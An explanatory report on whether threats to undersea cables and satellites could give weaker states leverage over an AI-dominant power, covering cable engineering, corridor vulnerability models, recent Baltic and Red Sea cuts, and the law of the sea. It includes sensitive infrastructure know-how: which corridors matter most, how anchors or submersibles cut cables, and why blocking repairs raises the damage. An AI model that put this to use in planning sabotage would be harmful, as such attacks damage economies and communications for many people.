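# Threats to Undersea Cables and Satellites as Leverage Against an AI-Dominant Power

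## What are these links, and when does a threat to them count as leverage?

Submarine communications cables are fibre-optic lines that carry data along the seabed between landmasses. Satellites also relay data, and they supply navigation signals, images of the ground and warning of missile launches. Modern economies and armed forces depend on both. Both are hard to guard because cables cross thousands of kilometres of open sea and satellites follow predictable paths that a rival can track. A state that had fallen far behind in artificial intelligence (AI) might therefore try to restrain the leader by threatening its cables and satellites.

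An AI-dominant power is a state whose lead in AI gives it a large and growing economic and military advantage over all others. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons would still limit what such a state could impose on nuclear-armed rivals. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power over Russia on issues where Russia would risk nuclear escalation. Winter-Levy thinks this limit could disappear if AI undermined nuclear-armed rivals' ability to retaliate. States without nuclear weapons never had the protection of that limit. Both nuclear and non-nuclear states therefore have reason to look for other ways to make the dominant power hesitate.

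A weaker state here means any state well behind the AI-dominant power, from a nuclear-armed great power to a small country with a coastguard and a fishing fleet. If China pulled far ahead, the United States would be a weaker state, though one with a large navy and space programme. Who leads matters because some countries are much more exposed than others. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observes in *Safeguarding Subsea Cables* that Russia relies far less on submarine cables than the United States or China, because it has land connections to Europe and Central Asia and trades less overseas. Other places have no land route at all. Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache (2026), in *Digital Chokepoints*, counted 14 cables connecting Taiwan to the world in 2023, 28 for Japan and 60 for Great Britain.

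### A cable from end to end

Data sent from a data centre to another continent first travels over fibre on land to a cable landing station at or near the coast. There, terminal equipment encodes the data onto light, and a separate unit feeds electric current into the cable, according to SubTel Forum's *How Submarine Fiber-Optic Cables Work*. The cable runs through a duct and a chamber under the beach, then out to sea.

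The fibres inside a cable work in pairs, one for each direction. New cables typically have 16 to 24 pairs in a casing about as thick as a garden hose (Burdette 2025, *The Economics of Submarine Cables*). Light weakens as it travels, so every 60 to 80 km a long cable has a repeater, which is a pressure-resistant housing with optical amplifiers inside. A 7,000 km Atlantic crossing needs roughly 90 to 115 repeaters, powered through a metal conductor in the cable. Near the shore, where anchors and fishing gear do the most damage, builders wrap the cable in steel wire and often bury it. In the deep ocean, a lighter cable lies on the seabed. The whole Atlantic system costs around $250 million, and a Pacific one can reach $400 million.

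At the far end, the light becomes ordinary network traffic again and continues overland, so a threat to "the cables" can be a threat to something on land. The traditional layout, with a single landing station on the coast, is becoming outdated. In *The Role of Governments in Subsea Cable Repair*, Kang (2026) describes newer layouts in which only the power equipment stays near the beach and the terminal equipment sits in a data centre. In *Subsea telecommunications cables* (2025), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy worried that many of the onward land links converge on the same data centres.

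The number of undersea cables depends on what one counts. *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) lists 607 systems in service in September 2026 and another 102 planned, leaving out lines that serve only governments, research networks or power transmission. One system can include several lines. The 14 transatlantic systems, for instance, make 18 separate crossings. Porcellacchia and colleagues, who study international links, use a figure of about 500.

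Together these cables carry over 99 per cent of intercontinental data traffic, according to the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The British committee put the share at 95 to 99 per cent. By either estimate satellites carry very little of this traffic, mainly because they have less capacity. Porcellacchia and colleagues put the capacity of a single modern cable at more than 500 terabits (trillion bits) per second (Tbps), and that of the whole of Starlink, the largest satellite network, at about 350 Tbps when it had some 7,000 satellites. Both figures are for capacity, and actual traffic is lower.

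### Who owns the cables and who mends them

Private companies own most of the network. In 2010 telephone companies used about three-quarters of international bandwidth and usually built cables in consortiums. Burdette found that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft now use about three-quarters, and companies like them are leading every new cable planned for the Atlantic. American-owned cables carry more of the world's data than a list of owners suggests, because data often cross several cables on one journey. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of global data flows pass through at least one American-owned cable.

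Undersea cables suffer 150 to 200 routine faults a year, according to Kang, and the European cable industry told the British committee that fishing and dragged anchors cause 70 to 80 per cent of them. Most owners don't keep their own repair ship. They pay into regional agreements that keep ships and spare cable ready, or they sign a private contract for a particular system. When a cable fails, engineers on shore run electrical and optical tests to estimate where the fault lies. The crew of a repair ship then loads matching spare cable, sails to the site, lifts the damaged section, cuts it out and splices in a replacement. Each joint can hold the ship in one place for a day or more, so the crew needs a spell of good weather.

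About 70 ships in the world can repair undersea cables, by ITU's count, but only 20 to 25 have repair as their main job. The average wait before a repair begins rose from under 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024. A long wait means a long outage only where traffic has no other route, because restoring the connection then depends on a repair ship. Where other routes exist, Kang points out, slow repair is a commercial inconvenience.

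### Satellites and their orbits

A satellite service consists of the spacecraft, the radio links to and from it, and the stations or terminals on the ground. A "counterspace weapon" is any means of attacking any of these parts, from jamming to physical destruction. A satellite's uses depend largely on its altitude.

Low Earth orbit extends to about 2,000 km. Cook (2026), in *How China's space weapons could threaten America*, reports more than 16,000 active satellites there, over two-thirds of which belong to SpaceX, the company behind Starlink. Satellites at this height can take detailed pictures, and their signals travel a short distance, which keeps latency (the time data take to reach their destination and come back) low. But each satellite covers only a small part of the Earth at a time and soon passes out of view, so continuous service requires a constellation, a fleet of satellites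 working as one network.

Medium Earth orbit is the wide region above low Earth orbit. It is best known for navigation satellites, such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), which fly at about 20,000 km. A receiver on the ground works out its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and a few dozen satellites are enough to serve the whole planet. Telephone networks, banks and power grids also use these signals to keep time.

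Geostationary orbit is a ring about 35,800 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, matching the planet's rotation, so it appears fixed in the sky. That suits broadcasting, weather observation and missile warning, which requires constant observation of the places where a launch might occur. But the satellite is so far away that a question sent through it and the answer take about half a second in total, even at the speed of light.

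The number of satellites doing a job matters as much as their altitude. Experts Cook consulted thought that losing one Starlink satellite would do little harm, but that losing one of America's few advanced spy satellites could do much more.

### Deterring, compelling and leverage

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, described deterrence as persuading an adversary not to act, and gave two ways to do it. The first, which strategists call deterrence by denial, is to make the adversary's goal look too hard or too uncertain to reach. The second, deterrence by punishment, is to threaten penalties that outweigh what the adversary would gain.

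The difference between punishment and denial matters here because the same attack can serve either purpose. Suppose an AI-dominant power is preparing to invade a neighbour. Cutting its ocean cables afterwards would not stop the invasion, so a threat to do so can work only as punishment. Disabling the satellites that guide the invading force might make the invasion fail, so a threat to do that is denial. An advantage of denial is that the defender need not convince anyone it is willing to inflict pain for its own sake, since it would be defending itself anyway.

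Deterring an act is also different from compelling one. A deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from doing something, such as attacking. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make the target do something, such as share its most advanced AI systems, or stop something already under way. Compellent demands are generally harder to win because a state that hands something over has given way in public, while a deterred state can always say it never meant to attack. A compellent demand also needs a deadline, and the target needs some assurance that the threat will end once it complies.

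Leverage is the ability to make another state act, or refrain from acting, by threatening something it values. It depends on harm that has not happened yet, so once a state has cut a cable, only the prospect of further cuts, or of interference with the repair, gives the victim a reason to concede. Secret sabotage produces little leverage on its own. A saboteur gains by leaving everyone unsure whether an anchor dragged by accident, but a state making a demand has to let the target know, at least in private, who is making it and what would satisfy it. Elisabeth Braw of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made a similar point about deterring sabotage to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. She said governments should be announcing that suspicious activity will bring a particular response, but that nobody had decided what the response would be.

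### Four tests of a threat

For a threat against cables or satellites to give a weaker state leverage over an AI-dominant power, four things have to be true.

1. The weaker state must be able to do the damage. It needs ships, missiles, jammers or other means that can reach enough of the links.
2. It must keep that ability when attacked first. Nuclear strategists ask the same of a nuclear arsenal, which deters only if enough of it would survive to strike back. A few specialised submarines in one harbour would fail this test if the leader could sink them on the first morning.
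3. The damage must hurt the target badly enough and for long enough. Spare routes, replacement satellites and repair ships all count against the threat here.
4. The target must believe that the weaker state would go through with it. Winter-Levy described contests between nuclear powers as turning less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the greater risk. A weaker state that expects ruinous retaliation may have the means and still not be believed.

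A threat has to pass all of these tests, and passing one is little evidence that it will pass the others. For example, a small coastal state might threaten to cut one cable unless an AI-dominant power lifts its sanctions. It can do the damage, since Porcellacchia and colleagues note that a fishing vessel dragging an anchor is enough. It might well keep that ability under attack, because the leader can hardly sink every fishing boat in advance. The leader may even believe the threat, but it has no reason to care. Porcellacchia and colleagues modelled the world's data traffic and found that removing any single cable caused almost no loss, because carriers sent the data another way. The British committee likewise found that rerouting is automatic and that users seldom notice. What remains is the repair bill, which CSIS puts at $1 million to $3 million on average, too little to make a large state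 change its sanctions policy.

The same act can do much more harm to a different target. In 2023 Taiwan's Matsu Islands lost the only two cables that supplied their internet, and about 14,000 residents were largely offline for six weeks. Taiwanese authorities blamed two Chinese vessels, though nobody confirmed that the damage was deliberate. A single break in the wrong place can also hurt a larger country. In 2013 a severed cable near Alexandria cut Egypt's internet speeds by 60 per cent. An AI-dominant power with many cables and long land borders would be much less exposed than Matsu or Egypt, so a weaker state would have to threaten a large part of its network at once to gain leverage.

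## How much would cutting cables cost a dominant power?

A large state that loses one of its many cables pays little more than the repair bill. Nobody has yet severed a large part of the modern network, so estimating the cost of losing many cables at once requires a model. *Digital Chokepoints*, a July 2026 draft paper by Porcellacchia and colleagues, removes cables from a simulated internet and estimates what each country would lose.

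Some studies report the share of the world's data that normally runs through certain cables. Others estimate the income that countries would lose after carriers had rerouted the data, and these numbers are far smaller. Lost income is the better measure of what a threat could do to a dominant power, meaning the state with the greatest economic and military strength of its time. The United States holds that position today, so American losses are the relevant ones.

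### A simulated internet

The model represents the network of 2023. Owners publish where a cable lands but rarely its exact path, so the researchers estimated each path from the shape of the seabed. The typical estimate was 3 per cent longer than the owner's declared length. International links over land are harder to trace, so the researchers tried thousands of possible layouts and kept the one that best matched measured latencies between cities. The research firm TeleGeography supplied estimates of how much data each pair of countries exchanges.

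Firms in the model need data from many places, including their own country. They pay a carrier to bring the data, and their workers lose time waiting for it. Carriers compete, so they send data by the quickest route available. Every route slows down as it fills up, according to this formula:

latency = latency when empty × [1 + 0.24 × (traffic ÷ capacity)²]

A full cable is therefore 24 per cent slower than an empty one, and a cable with twice the traffic it can comfortably carry takes about twice as long. The researchers estimated the 0.24 by comparing latency on the same route at busy and quiet hours of the day.

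The model simulates an attack by deleting cables and letting the carriers choose routes again. The displaced data takes longer routes and crowds them, which slows other data that never used the deleted cables. Carriers then move some of that data too, and the calculation continues until no carrier can find a quicker route.

The last step is to convert delay into lost "welfare", which in the paper means a country's real income. For small disruptions, the percentage of income lost is about half the average percentage rise in latency across all the data the country uses. If a tenth of a country's data, weighted by what they cost to obtain, come from abroad and take 10 per cent longer to arrive, average latency rises by 1 per cent and income falls by about 0.5 per cent. The loss is smaller for a country that gets most of its data at home.

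### Traffic at risk and income at risk

Cables bunch together in corridors, which are stretches of sea where many of them run close to one another. Most of the busiest corridors are also old shipping lanes. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimated how much of the world's data traffic crossed each one in 2023:

| Corridor | Cables | Share of global traffic on the 15 largest | Share on all cables |
|---|---|---|---|
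| English Channel and British approaches | 44 | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| US East Coast, New York to Virginia | 32 | 19.8% | 20.4% |
| Strait of Malacca and Singapore | 29 | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| Suez, Mediterranean side | 13 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Around Taiwan | 17 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Red Sea | 17 | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Cutting 15 cables in either of the top two corridors would disrupt 20 to 25 per cent of global data flows. Attacking both would disrupt less than 45 per cent, because some data, such as data going from New York to London, can cross both corridors.

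These shares don't account for rerouting, so they overstate the harm to data on the severed cables, most of which would arrive by another path. They also leave out the congestion that the rerouted data would cause elsewhere.

To estimate the harm that would remain after traffic was rerouted, the researchers divided the oceans into squares about 200 km across, deleted every cable in one square at a time and recalculated the world's income. The largest losses came from squares in the Strait of Malacca, the Red Sea and Suez route, and the Atlantic east of Newfoundland. Deleting the cables in squares in the Pacific and the East and South China Seas caused small losses, even in squares that carry a lot of traffic, because the cables there are numerous and spread out.

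The paper presents these losses as shaded maps, so it gives a traffic figure for the much-quoted attack on 15 cables but no figure for the lost income. It also gives no figure for the loss to the United States in the text, tables or appendix.

The way the model works suggests that America's loss would be modest for the size of the attack, because American firms can find a great deal of data without crossing an ocean and the country's cables land on more than one coast. But losing the East Coast corridor would push a fifth of the world's traffic onto the remaining cables, and the congestion would affect the United States too. Frazier (2026), a legal scholar, is more pessimistic in *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era*, warning that there is "no backup plan" if a significant number of the roughly 20 cables between Europe and North America fail, but does not estimate the cost.

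### Taiwan and the South China Sea

Porcellacchia and colleagues simulated a case in which Taiwan could not reroute its data through other cables. They disabled every cable in the Taiwan Strait or within 100 km of the island, and assumed that satellites could carry 1 per cent of the previous traffic, which is more than Taiwan could manage today. Taiwan's loss exceeded 2.2, presumably per cent, since the map gives no unit but the paper's other maps of losses use per cent. Taiwan's neighbours lost little, because their data could move to the many cables still working.

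The loss is only 2.2 per cent for an island that is almost completely cut off because the model treats data from different countries as partial substitutes, so firms that lose foreign data use more domestic data. If a country gets a tenth of its data from abroad, weighted by cost as before, and loses all of it, the paper's formula gives a fall in income of about 2.6 per cent with mid-range settings.

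That description may fit a firm that loses some of its sources of information, but it fits badly where the missing connection is essential, as when a bank cannot process payments because its records are on a server abroad. The model also compares two settled states of the economy and leaves out the confusion of the first days. The true loss from a sudden and total cut-off could well be larger.

The researchers also simulated a war in the South China Sea that disables 82 cable systems. Losses were large across the region and reached countries in Africa and the Near East that depend on those cables. No single square of that sea had mattered much because traffic could go through the squares around it, which is impossible when the whole sea is cut off. A cut on this scale would do much of its harm to countries outside the conflict.

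### How far to trust the estimates

The weakest assumption in the model is that data account for half of all production costs, counting both fees to carriers and the time workers spend waiting. The researchers use this share to convert delay into lost income. Spending on telecommunications is only about 1.3 per cent of national income, so nearly all of the assumed cost is waiting time.

The figure of one half is an indirect estimate based on markups in the price of international access. In countries where one owner or a few control the international connection, access costs more than distance alone would explain. In the model, a heavier weight for data makes customers cut back more sharply when the price rises, which limits the markup a seller can add. A smaller markup therefore implies a heavier weight. The method gives a wide range, from 0.31 to 0.59.

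Losses are almost proportional to this number. At the bottom of its range, Taiwan's loss would be about 1.4 per cent instead of 2.2. If telecommunications spending were the whole cost of data, the loss would be under 0.1 per cent, though such spending surely leaves out part of that cost.

Another weakness is that the model may overestimate capacity. It uses what each cable could carry with the best equipment of the time, but many owners have installed less capacity than that. After a large attack, carriers would have to add equipment before the surviving cables could take the extra load, so the first weeks would be worse than in the simulation. The 2023 network is also out of date. Two large cables that avoid the South China Sea, Echo and Bifrost, have been in service since 2025.

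The draft also contains an unexplained discrepancy. The text puts the busiest square in the Irish Sea, with 8.2 per cent of global traffic, but a table gives 10.4 per cent for a square off New York. The difference may arise because the researchers split each cable's traffic among all the squares it crosses for the map behind the first figure, but counted each cable's full flow for the table. They describe both figures as shares of global traffic.

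The model does better when compared with the routes that data actually take. A traceroute is a test that lists the machines a message passes through. The researchers matched a large collection of traceroutes to cables and looked at pairs of cities with at least five tests. For those pairs, 54 per cent of the cables the model predicted appeared in the tests, compared with 14 per cent of cables guessed at random from the right regions. Traceroutes are often incomplete, which may explain some of the misses. The model therefore seems reasonable for estimating which parts of the network are busy but poor for predicting the route of any particular message.

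### What recent cuts did

Two cables in the Baltic Sea broke within a day of each other in November 2024, one between Sweden and Lithuania and the other between Finland and Germany. The RIPE NCC, which manages internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, runs a network of devices that test their connections to one another every four minutes. Aben's *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?* compares the tests from before and after each break. About 20 per cent of the paths between Sweden and Lithuania slowed down, as did about 30 per cent of those between Finland and Germany. Delays rose by 10 to 20 milliseconds on the worst-affected tenth of the Swedish–Lithuanian paths.

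Neither break led to more lost data. Latency also jumped in a single step, whereas overloaded cables would have slowed gradually as traffic built up. Aben took both as signs of enough spare capacity. When a cable between Sweden and Latvia broke in January 2025, *Analysing the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts with RIPE Atlas* (Viviers, 2025) again found delays of 5 to 20 milliseconds and no lost data.

The Baltic measurements agree with the model's finding that small cuts do almost no harm, but they are not a precise test of it. The model's typical error in predicting latency between two countries is about 30 milliseconds, more than most of these delays. The measurements are also little help in predicting the effects of a large attack. Aben warned that they show only in hindsight how the network coped, and that nobody can tell from them what would happen "if many are severed".

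On 24 February 2024 three cables in the Red Sea failed, probably because the anchor of a ship crippled by a missile cut them. Madory, in *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*, found disruption among internet providers from East Africa to South-East Asia. How much traffic the cuts affected is still in dispute, and outsiders have no good way to settle it because companies keep their traffic figures private. Wooden (2024), in *Red Sea cable cuts’ impact was ‘severely underestimated’*, reports that the network company HGC put it at 25 per cent of traffic, while its competitor RETN put it at close to 70 per cent of the data flowing between Europe and Asia.

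Average internet speeds in the United States, far from the break, did not appear to change, according to speed tests in *Three Fiber-Optic Cables Were Cut in the Red Sea* (2024). This is weak evidence because such tests would miss delays on business links to Asia, but it is consistent with the model.

More cables failed near the Saudi city of Jeddah in September 2025. Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025) lists India and Pakistan among the countries with degraded connections. Microsoft warned its cloud customers to expect delays on traffic through the Middle East and said other traffic was unaffected. The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced a day later that it had resolved the problem by rerouting traffic. Repairing the cables was estimated to take two to six weeks.

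The network-monitoring company Kentik found in *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025) that other cloud providers were also hit, and that Microsoft's service might have been among the least affected. A company with capacity on many cables can switch quickly, while a small internet provider that buys all its capacity on one or two may have to find a new supplier during a shortage.

Cable cuts do more damage when few spare routes remain, as in East Africa in 2024. Two cables failed off the African coast on 12 May while the three Red Sea cables were still broken, according to Cloudflare's *East African Internet connectivity again impacted by submarine cable cuts*. Tanzania had the most severe disruption in the traffic measurements of Kentik's *East Africa Struck by More Submarine Cable Woes*. The region had relied partly on the two cables that failed in May to make up for the loss of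 the first three. Damage can therefore stay small through several cuts and then rise steeply, and no recent event shows how many cuts it would take to reach that point in a country as well connected as the United States.

### Routes that fail together

Counting cables can exaggerate how many independent routes a country has, because two cables with different owners and different paths across the ocean may still come ashore on the same short stretch of coast. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, looked for such overlaps in public maps of 68 cable systems on 12 intercontinental routes. For every pair of cables serving the same route, they checked whether both had landing points within a common coastal zone 25 km in radius.

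Every pair did on the routes in East Asia and between India and the Gulf, as did 81 per cent of pairs in the Red Sea and 52 per cent in the Pacific. The Atlantic had the lowest share, at 31 per cent (17 of 55 pairs). Changing the radius to 10 or 50 km did not change the Atlantic result.

To see whether shared landings matter in practice, Sahoo and Acharya collected 11 pairs of cables, each damaged by a single event in 2024. Ten of the pairs shared a coastal zone, compared with about a tenth of pairs drawn from different routes. The exception was the pair that broke in the Baltic that November, which land 357 km apart but cross at sea.

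Eleven pairs from a single year are a small sample, and a shared landing zone does not mean that one accident will break both cables. The study is moderately good news for a dominant power on the Atlantic, since more than two-thirds of the pairs there don't share a zone. But it is also a reason for caution about the model, because an attack or accident on shore could remove some of the alternative routes that the simulated carriers use.

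### How long repairs would take

The losses in the model are annual rates, so a country that loses income at a rate of 2.2 per cent a year for one month loses about 0.2 per cent of that year's income. The time needed for repairs therefore matters as much as the number of cuts.

Estimates of repair time vary. Porcellacchia and colleagues say that repairing a single cable usually takes one to three weeks. Frazier, drawing on an industry report, gives an average of 78 days in 2022 and 32 days in 2025. The ITU's figure of more than 50 days covers only the wait before work begins. The sources probably start counting at different points, and a few very long repairs can raise an average.

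All of them describe years in which faults arrived a few at a time. The 20 to 25 specialist repair ships operate from ports around the world. If an attack severed 15 cables in one corridor, three ships could get there promptly, and each repair took ten days, the first three cables would be back after ten days and the last three after 50. Carriers would presumably repair the most important cables first, so the loss would shrink well before the final repair.

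The repair fleet could not grow quickly, because building a ship can take up to five years. Existing ships might also be sent to other jobs first. Frazier warns American cable owners not to expect priority for their repairs on foreign-flagged ships.

War would lengthen these repair times further. The Red Sea offers a rough comparison. A cable called PEACE broke there in March 2025 and was working again about three weeks later, according to Gulf News' *Red Sea cable chaos* (2025). The three cables that failed in February 2024, when Yemen's Houthi movement was firing on ships, were all still out of service after 11 weeks. Rashid, in *Why the AI economy can't rely on a single digital Suez*, blames insurers for withdrawing cover and naval restrictions for keeping repair ships away. Rashid runs a company that sells a competing land route through Iraq, so has a reason to stress the dangers of sea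 routes. But IEEE ComSoc's *HGC Global Communications, DE-CIX & Intelsat perspectives on damaged Red Sea internet cables* (2024) also lists permits and Yemen's civil war among the likely causes of delay.

A repair ship is an easy target while it holds its position over a break. Frazier cites an industry observer who expected such ships to demand a military escort before sailing into a conflict. Porcellacchia and colleagues note that repair may be impossible in an active war zone.

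On very pessimistic assumptions, the United States would lose income at the rate estimated for a Taiwan with no working cables, and repairs would take 78 days. The cost would be roughly 0.5 per cent of a year's income, or about $140 billion for an economy of roughly $30 trillion. That is a serious loss, but a dominant power might accept it to win something it cared about. If fighting kept repair ships away for a year, the same damage would cost more than four times as much. A weaker state would therefore gain far more leverage from being able to keep cables broken than from the first round of cuts.

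## Could a weaker state cut enough cables before it was stopped?

Ships break undersea cables by accident every week, but to hurt a dominant power, a weaker state would have to break 15 or more at about the same time, in corridors that the other side patrols, and then make the area too dangerous for repair ships. It could probably manage a first round of cuts by surprise, but keeping the cables broken while a much stronger navy hunted its ships and submarines would be far harder.

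### Anchors, submarines and uncrewed vehicles

The cheapest way to attack a cable is to drag a merchant ship's anchor across it. Any state with a port can get such a ship, and because the busiest cable corridors follow old shipping lanes, a passing ship attracts little attention. Frazier mentions a ship that damaged six cables with its anchor in 2008. But the anchor has to reach the seabed, so the method works only in shallow seas. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (Mok, 2026) gives average depths of 55 metres for the Baltic and 150 metres for the Taiwan Strait, but most of an ocean cable's route lies under thousands of metres of water.

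Dragging an anchor is also slow and unreliable. On 31 December 2025, the cargo ship Fitburg dragged its anchor chain and part of the anchor along the floor of the Gulf of Finland for about 130 km. It crossed nine telecommunications and electricity cables and a gas pipeline but damaged only two cables, according to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*. A Finnish court attributed the limited damage to chance. A year earlier, the oil tanker Eagle S damaged five cables while dragging its anchor for about 90 km.

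Fishing boats may be more useful for finding cables than for cutting them. In October 2026 the British newspaper The Telegraph compared ship-tracking records with cable maps. It found that 17 Russian fishing vessels had lingered near cables or followed their routes more than 500 times over four and a half years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Na pokładach tych statków nigdy nie było ryb”. Tajemnicze manewry rosyjskich statków*. One of them manoeuvred near nine cables between western Europe and the United States. Fishing boats often move slowly for innocent reasons, but a NATO source told The Telegraph that some of these had never had a fish on board.

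Specialised submarines and the small submersibles they carry can reach much deeper cables. Opderbeck's *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables* lists China, Russia and the United States among the states with vessels that can attack them. Russia's belong to the Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research, a secretive military organisation known by its Russian acronym, GUGI. Such vessels are expensive and need highly trained crews, so even a great power is unlikely to have many.

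Uncrewed underwater vehicles could give poorer states some of the same reach. Frazier reports that Iran appears to have developed vehicles designed to attack fixed targets, and that Yemen's Houthi movement may already have them. These vehicles cost less than a submarine and put no crew at risk. But small ones can't store much energy, so they usually need a ship or a coast nearby.

China's work on deep-sea cutting is harder to judge. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had built a device able to cut cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres, which would put much of the ocean floor within reach. According to Mok, some analysts called the report sensational because it concerned an early design that engineers had tested only in a shallow tank. Others suspected that the publicity was meant to scare Western governments into demanding expensive armour on new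 cables. Mok still takes the research as a sign that China is more interested in disrupting cables than in protecting them. The report shows interest in the capability, but is poor evidence that China could use it in a war today.

### The Svalbard operation

Russia appears to have gone further, judging by events in the Arctic in spring 2026. Two cables, each 1,400 km long, connect the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard to the mainland at depths of up to 2,700 metres. They carry data from the world's largest satellite ground station, so an attack on them would also disrupt the operation of many satellites.

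Russian submarines came to the waters near Svalbard to rehearse an attack on cables, according to Reuters' *NATO allies foil Russian subsea cable sabotage plot*, published that September. Two Western officials, speaking anonymously, said that GUGI had used deep-sea submersibles to simulate deploying a new technology for disabling cables without leaving a trace of who was responsible. They declined to explain how it worked, but said that the Russians were practising for a conflict with NATO and had damaged no cables.

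Britain and Norway had made part of this public on 9 April, without mentioning the new technology, the location near Svalbard or the American role. In the UK government's *Defence Secretary No9 speech* (2026), John Healey described an attack submarine and two specialised GUGI submarines operating in the Atlantic north of Britain. He said GUGI's vessels were built to survey underwater infrastructure in peacetime and sabotage it in conflict. The UK government's *UK exposes covert Russian submarine operation in and around UK waters* adds that the attack submarine was a decoy for the other two.

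British forces followed the submarines around the clock with a frigate, helicopters and patrol aircraft, and dropped floating listening devices. The operation lasted more than a month and took 500 British personnel and over 450 hours of flying. Norway also sent a frigate and a patrol aircraft, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Statement from Defence Minister Tore O. Sandvik regarding Russian patrols* (2026). The allies let the Russian crews know they were being followed. The submarines left without completing their exercise.

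Meanwhile, British and Norwegian officials went to Moscow and told the Russians what they had learned. They hoped Russia would hesitate to use the technology once it knew others had discovered it. The warning made sense because the weapon's main attraction was secrecy. If a deep cable near Svalbard now failed without explanation, Russia would be the first suspect.

The story comes from governments that wanted to look in control, and the Kremlin denies sabotaging NATO countries. *UK admits Russian submarines operated over subsea cables for a month* (Thomas, 2026) presents the April disclosure as an embarrassment for Britain. The submarines had spent weeks in the British economic zone, and the Royal Navy had no submarine available to challenge them. Close tracking was enough to spoil a secret rehearsal, but it might not have stopped an attack by a crew that didn't mind being seen.

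### Accident or sabotage?

Proving who is responsible for a broken cable is difficult even when investigators know which ship broke it. The two Baltic cables that failed in November 2024 lay in the path of the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese bulk carrier that had dragged its anchor for 180 nautical miles (about 330 km) over a day and a half. The ship then sat at anchor in international waters for five weeks, according to Lloyd's List.

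AP's *Swedish report finds no evidence a Chinese-flagged ship intentionally damaged Baltic Sea* explains that China led the investigation and Sweden took part only as an observer. Chinese authorities let foreign officials board the ship but barred them from conducting criminal investigations or recording interviews there, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate cable damage* (2025). Sweden's accident investigators could not tell whether the crew had acted on purpose. One expert told Lloyd's List it was "highly implausible" that nobody had noticed the anchor for so long.

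Taiwan had much more success with the Hong Tai 58, a Chinese-crewed ship registered in Togo that cut a cable between Taiwan's main island and the Penghu islands in February 2025. Taiwanese authorities arrested the captain, charged him with intentional damage and won a three-year prison sentence that June. Mok notes that China played no part in the investigation. The damage occurred inside Taiwan's territorial sea, where Taiwan's police and courts could act.

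Some suspicious breaks turned out to be accidents. A Swedish prosecutor blamed the January 2025 break between Sweden and Latvia on weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. In what appears to be the same case, the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025) cites video of an anchor that had dropped from its bracket. When a cable between Lithuania and Latvia failed in January 2026, Latvian police suspected a ship but found no sign that it was responsible, AFP reported.

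Officials in several countries around the Baltic and North Seas are increasingly confident that the cable breaks there were accidents, not Kremlin operations, according to Martin's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (2026). The Fitburg verdict complicates that view. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court jailed the ship's captain for three and a half years and another crew member for two years and ten months (Reuters, *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member*, 2026).

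The court found that both men knew the anchor was dragging and let the ship carry on. It also found that someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters. But prosecutors did not accuse the captain of ordering this, and the convictions don't establish that any government was involved. Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal.

These cases are much better evidence of what a single ship can do than of what Russia or China intends. They also suggest that a state might choose this method for harassment because investigators may still be unable to say, after months of work, whether there was an attack.

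### The law beyond territorial waters

Location mattered so much in the Yi Peng 3 and Hong Tai 58 cases because of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The treaty gives a coastal state full jurisdiction over its territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. In the exclusive economic zone, which extends from there out to 200 nautical miles, the state controls fishing, minerals and installations, but foreign ships are free to pass. No state has sovereignty over the high seas beyond that zone.

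Outside territorial waters, a ship generally answers to the state whose flag it flies. The treaty requires every state to make it a crime to break a cable deliberately or through serious carelessness, but it gives the victim no general right to arrest a foreign crew. Many owners register their ships in countries that do little to oversee them. Even a state that is willing to act may have weak penalties. Frazier notes that the maximum American fine for deliberately breaking a cable is $5,000, under a law from 1888. Britain is proposing to update its own cable law, which is over 140 years old, according to UA.News' *Russian trawlers operated over Britain’s cables more than 500 times*.

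Finland is testing how far a coastal state can go against a ship that damages cables. On 25 December 2024, after the Eagle S broke its first cable, Finnish authorities asked the crew about the anchors. The crew falsely said both were secure, then sailed on and damaged four more cables. The authorities persuaded the ship to enter Finland's territorial sea, then boarded it.

The legal dispute was over Article 97 of the treaty, which lets only the flag state or a sailor's home country prosecute after a collision or other "incident of navigation". *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case in October 2025 because it considered dragging an anchor such an incident. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2026. According to the article, the appeal judges reasoned that the anchor might have dropped by accident, but carrying on for more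 than three hours after the authorities' call was no accident, and the damage took effect in Finland. They sent the case back for trial, though the three officers had already left the country.

The court that convicted the Fitburg's crew also accepted that Finland had jurisdiction. If these decisions survive further appeals, other coastal states may copy them. They would still need to catch the ship, and they could not prosecute a submarine's crew in the same way, because warships on the high seas are immune from the jurisdiction of every state but their own.

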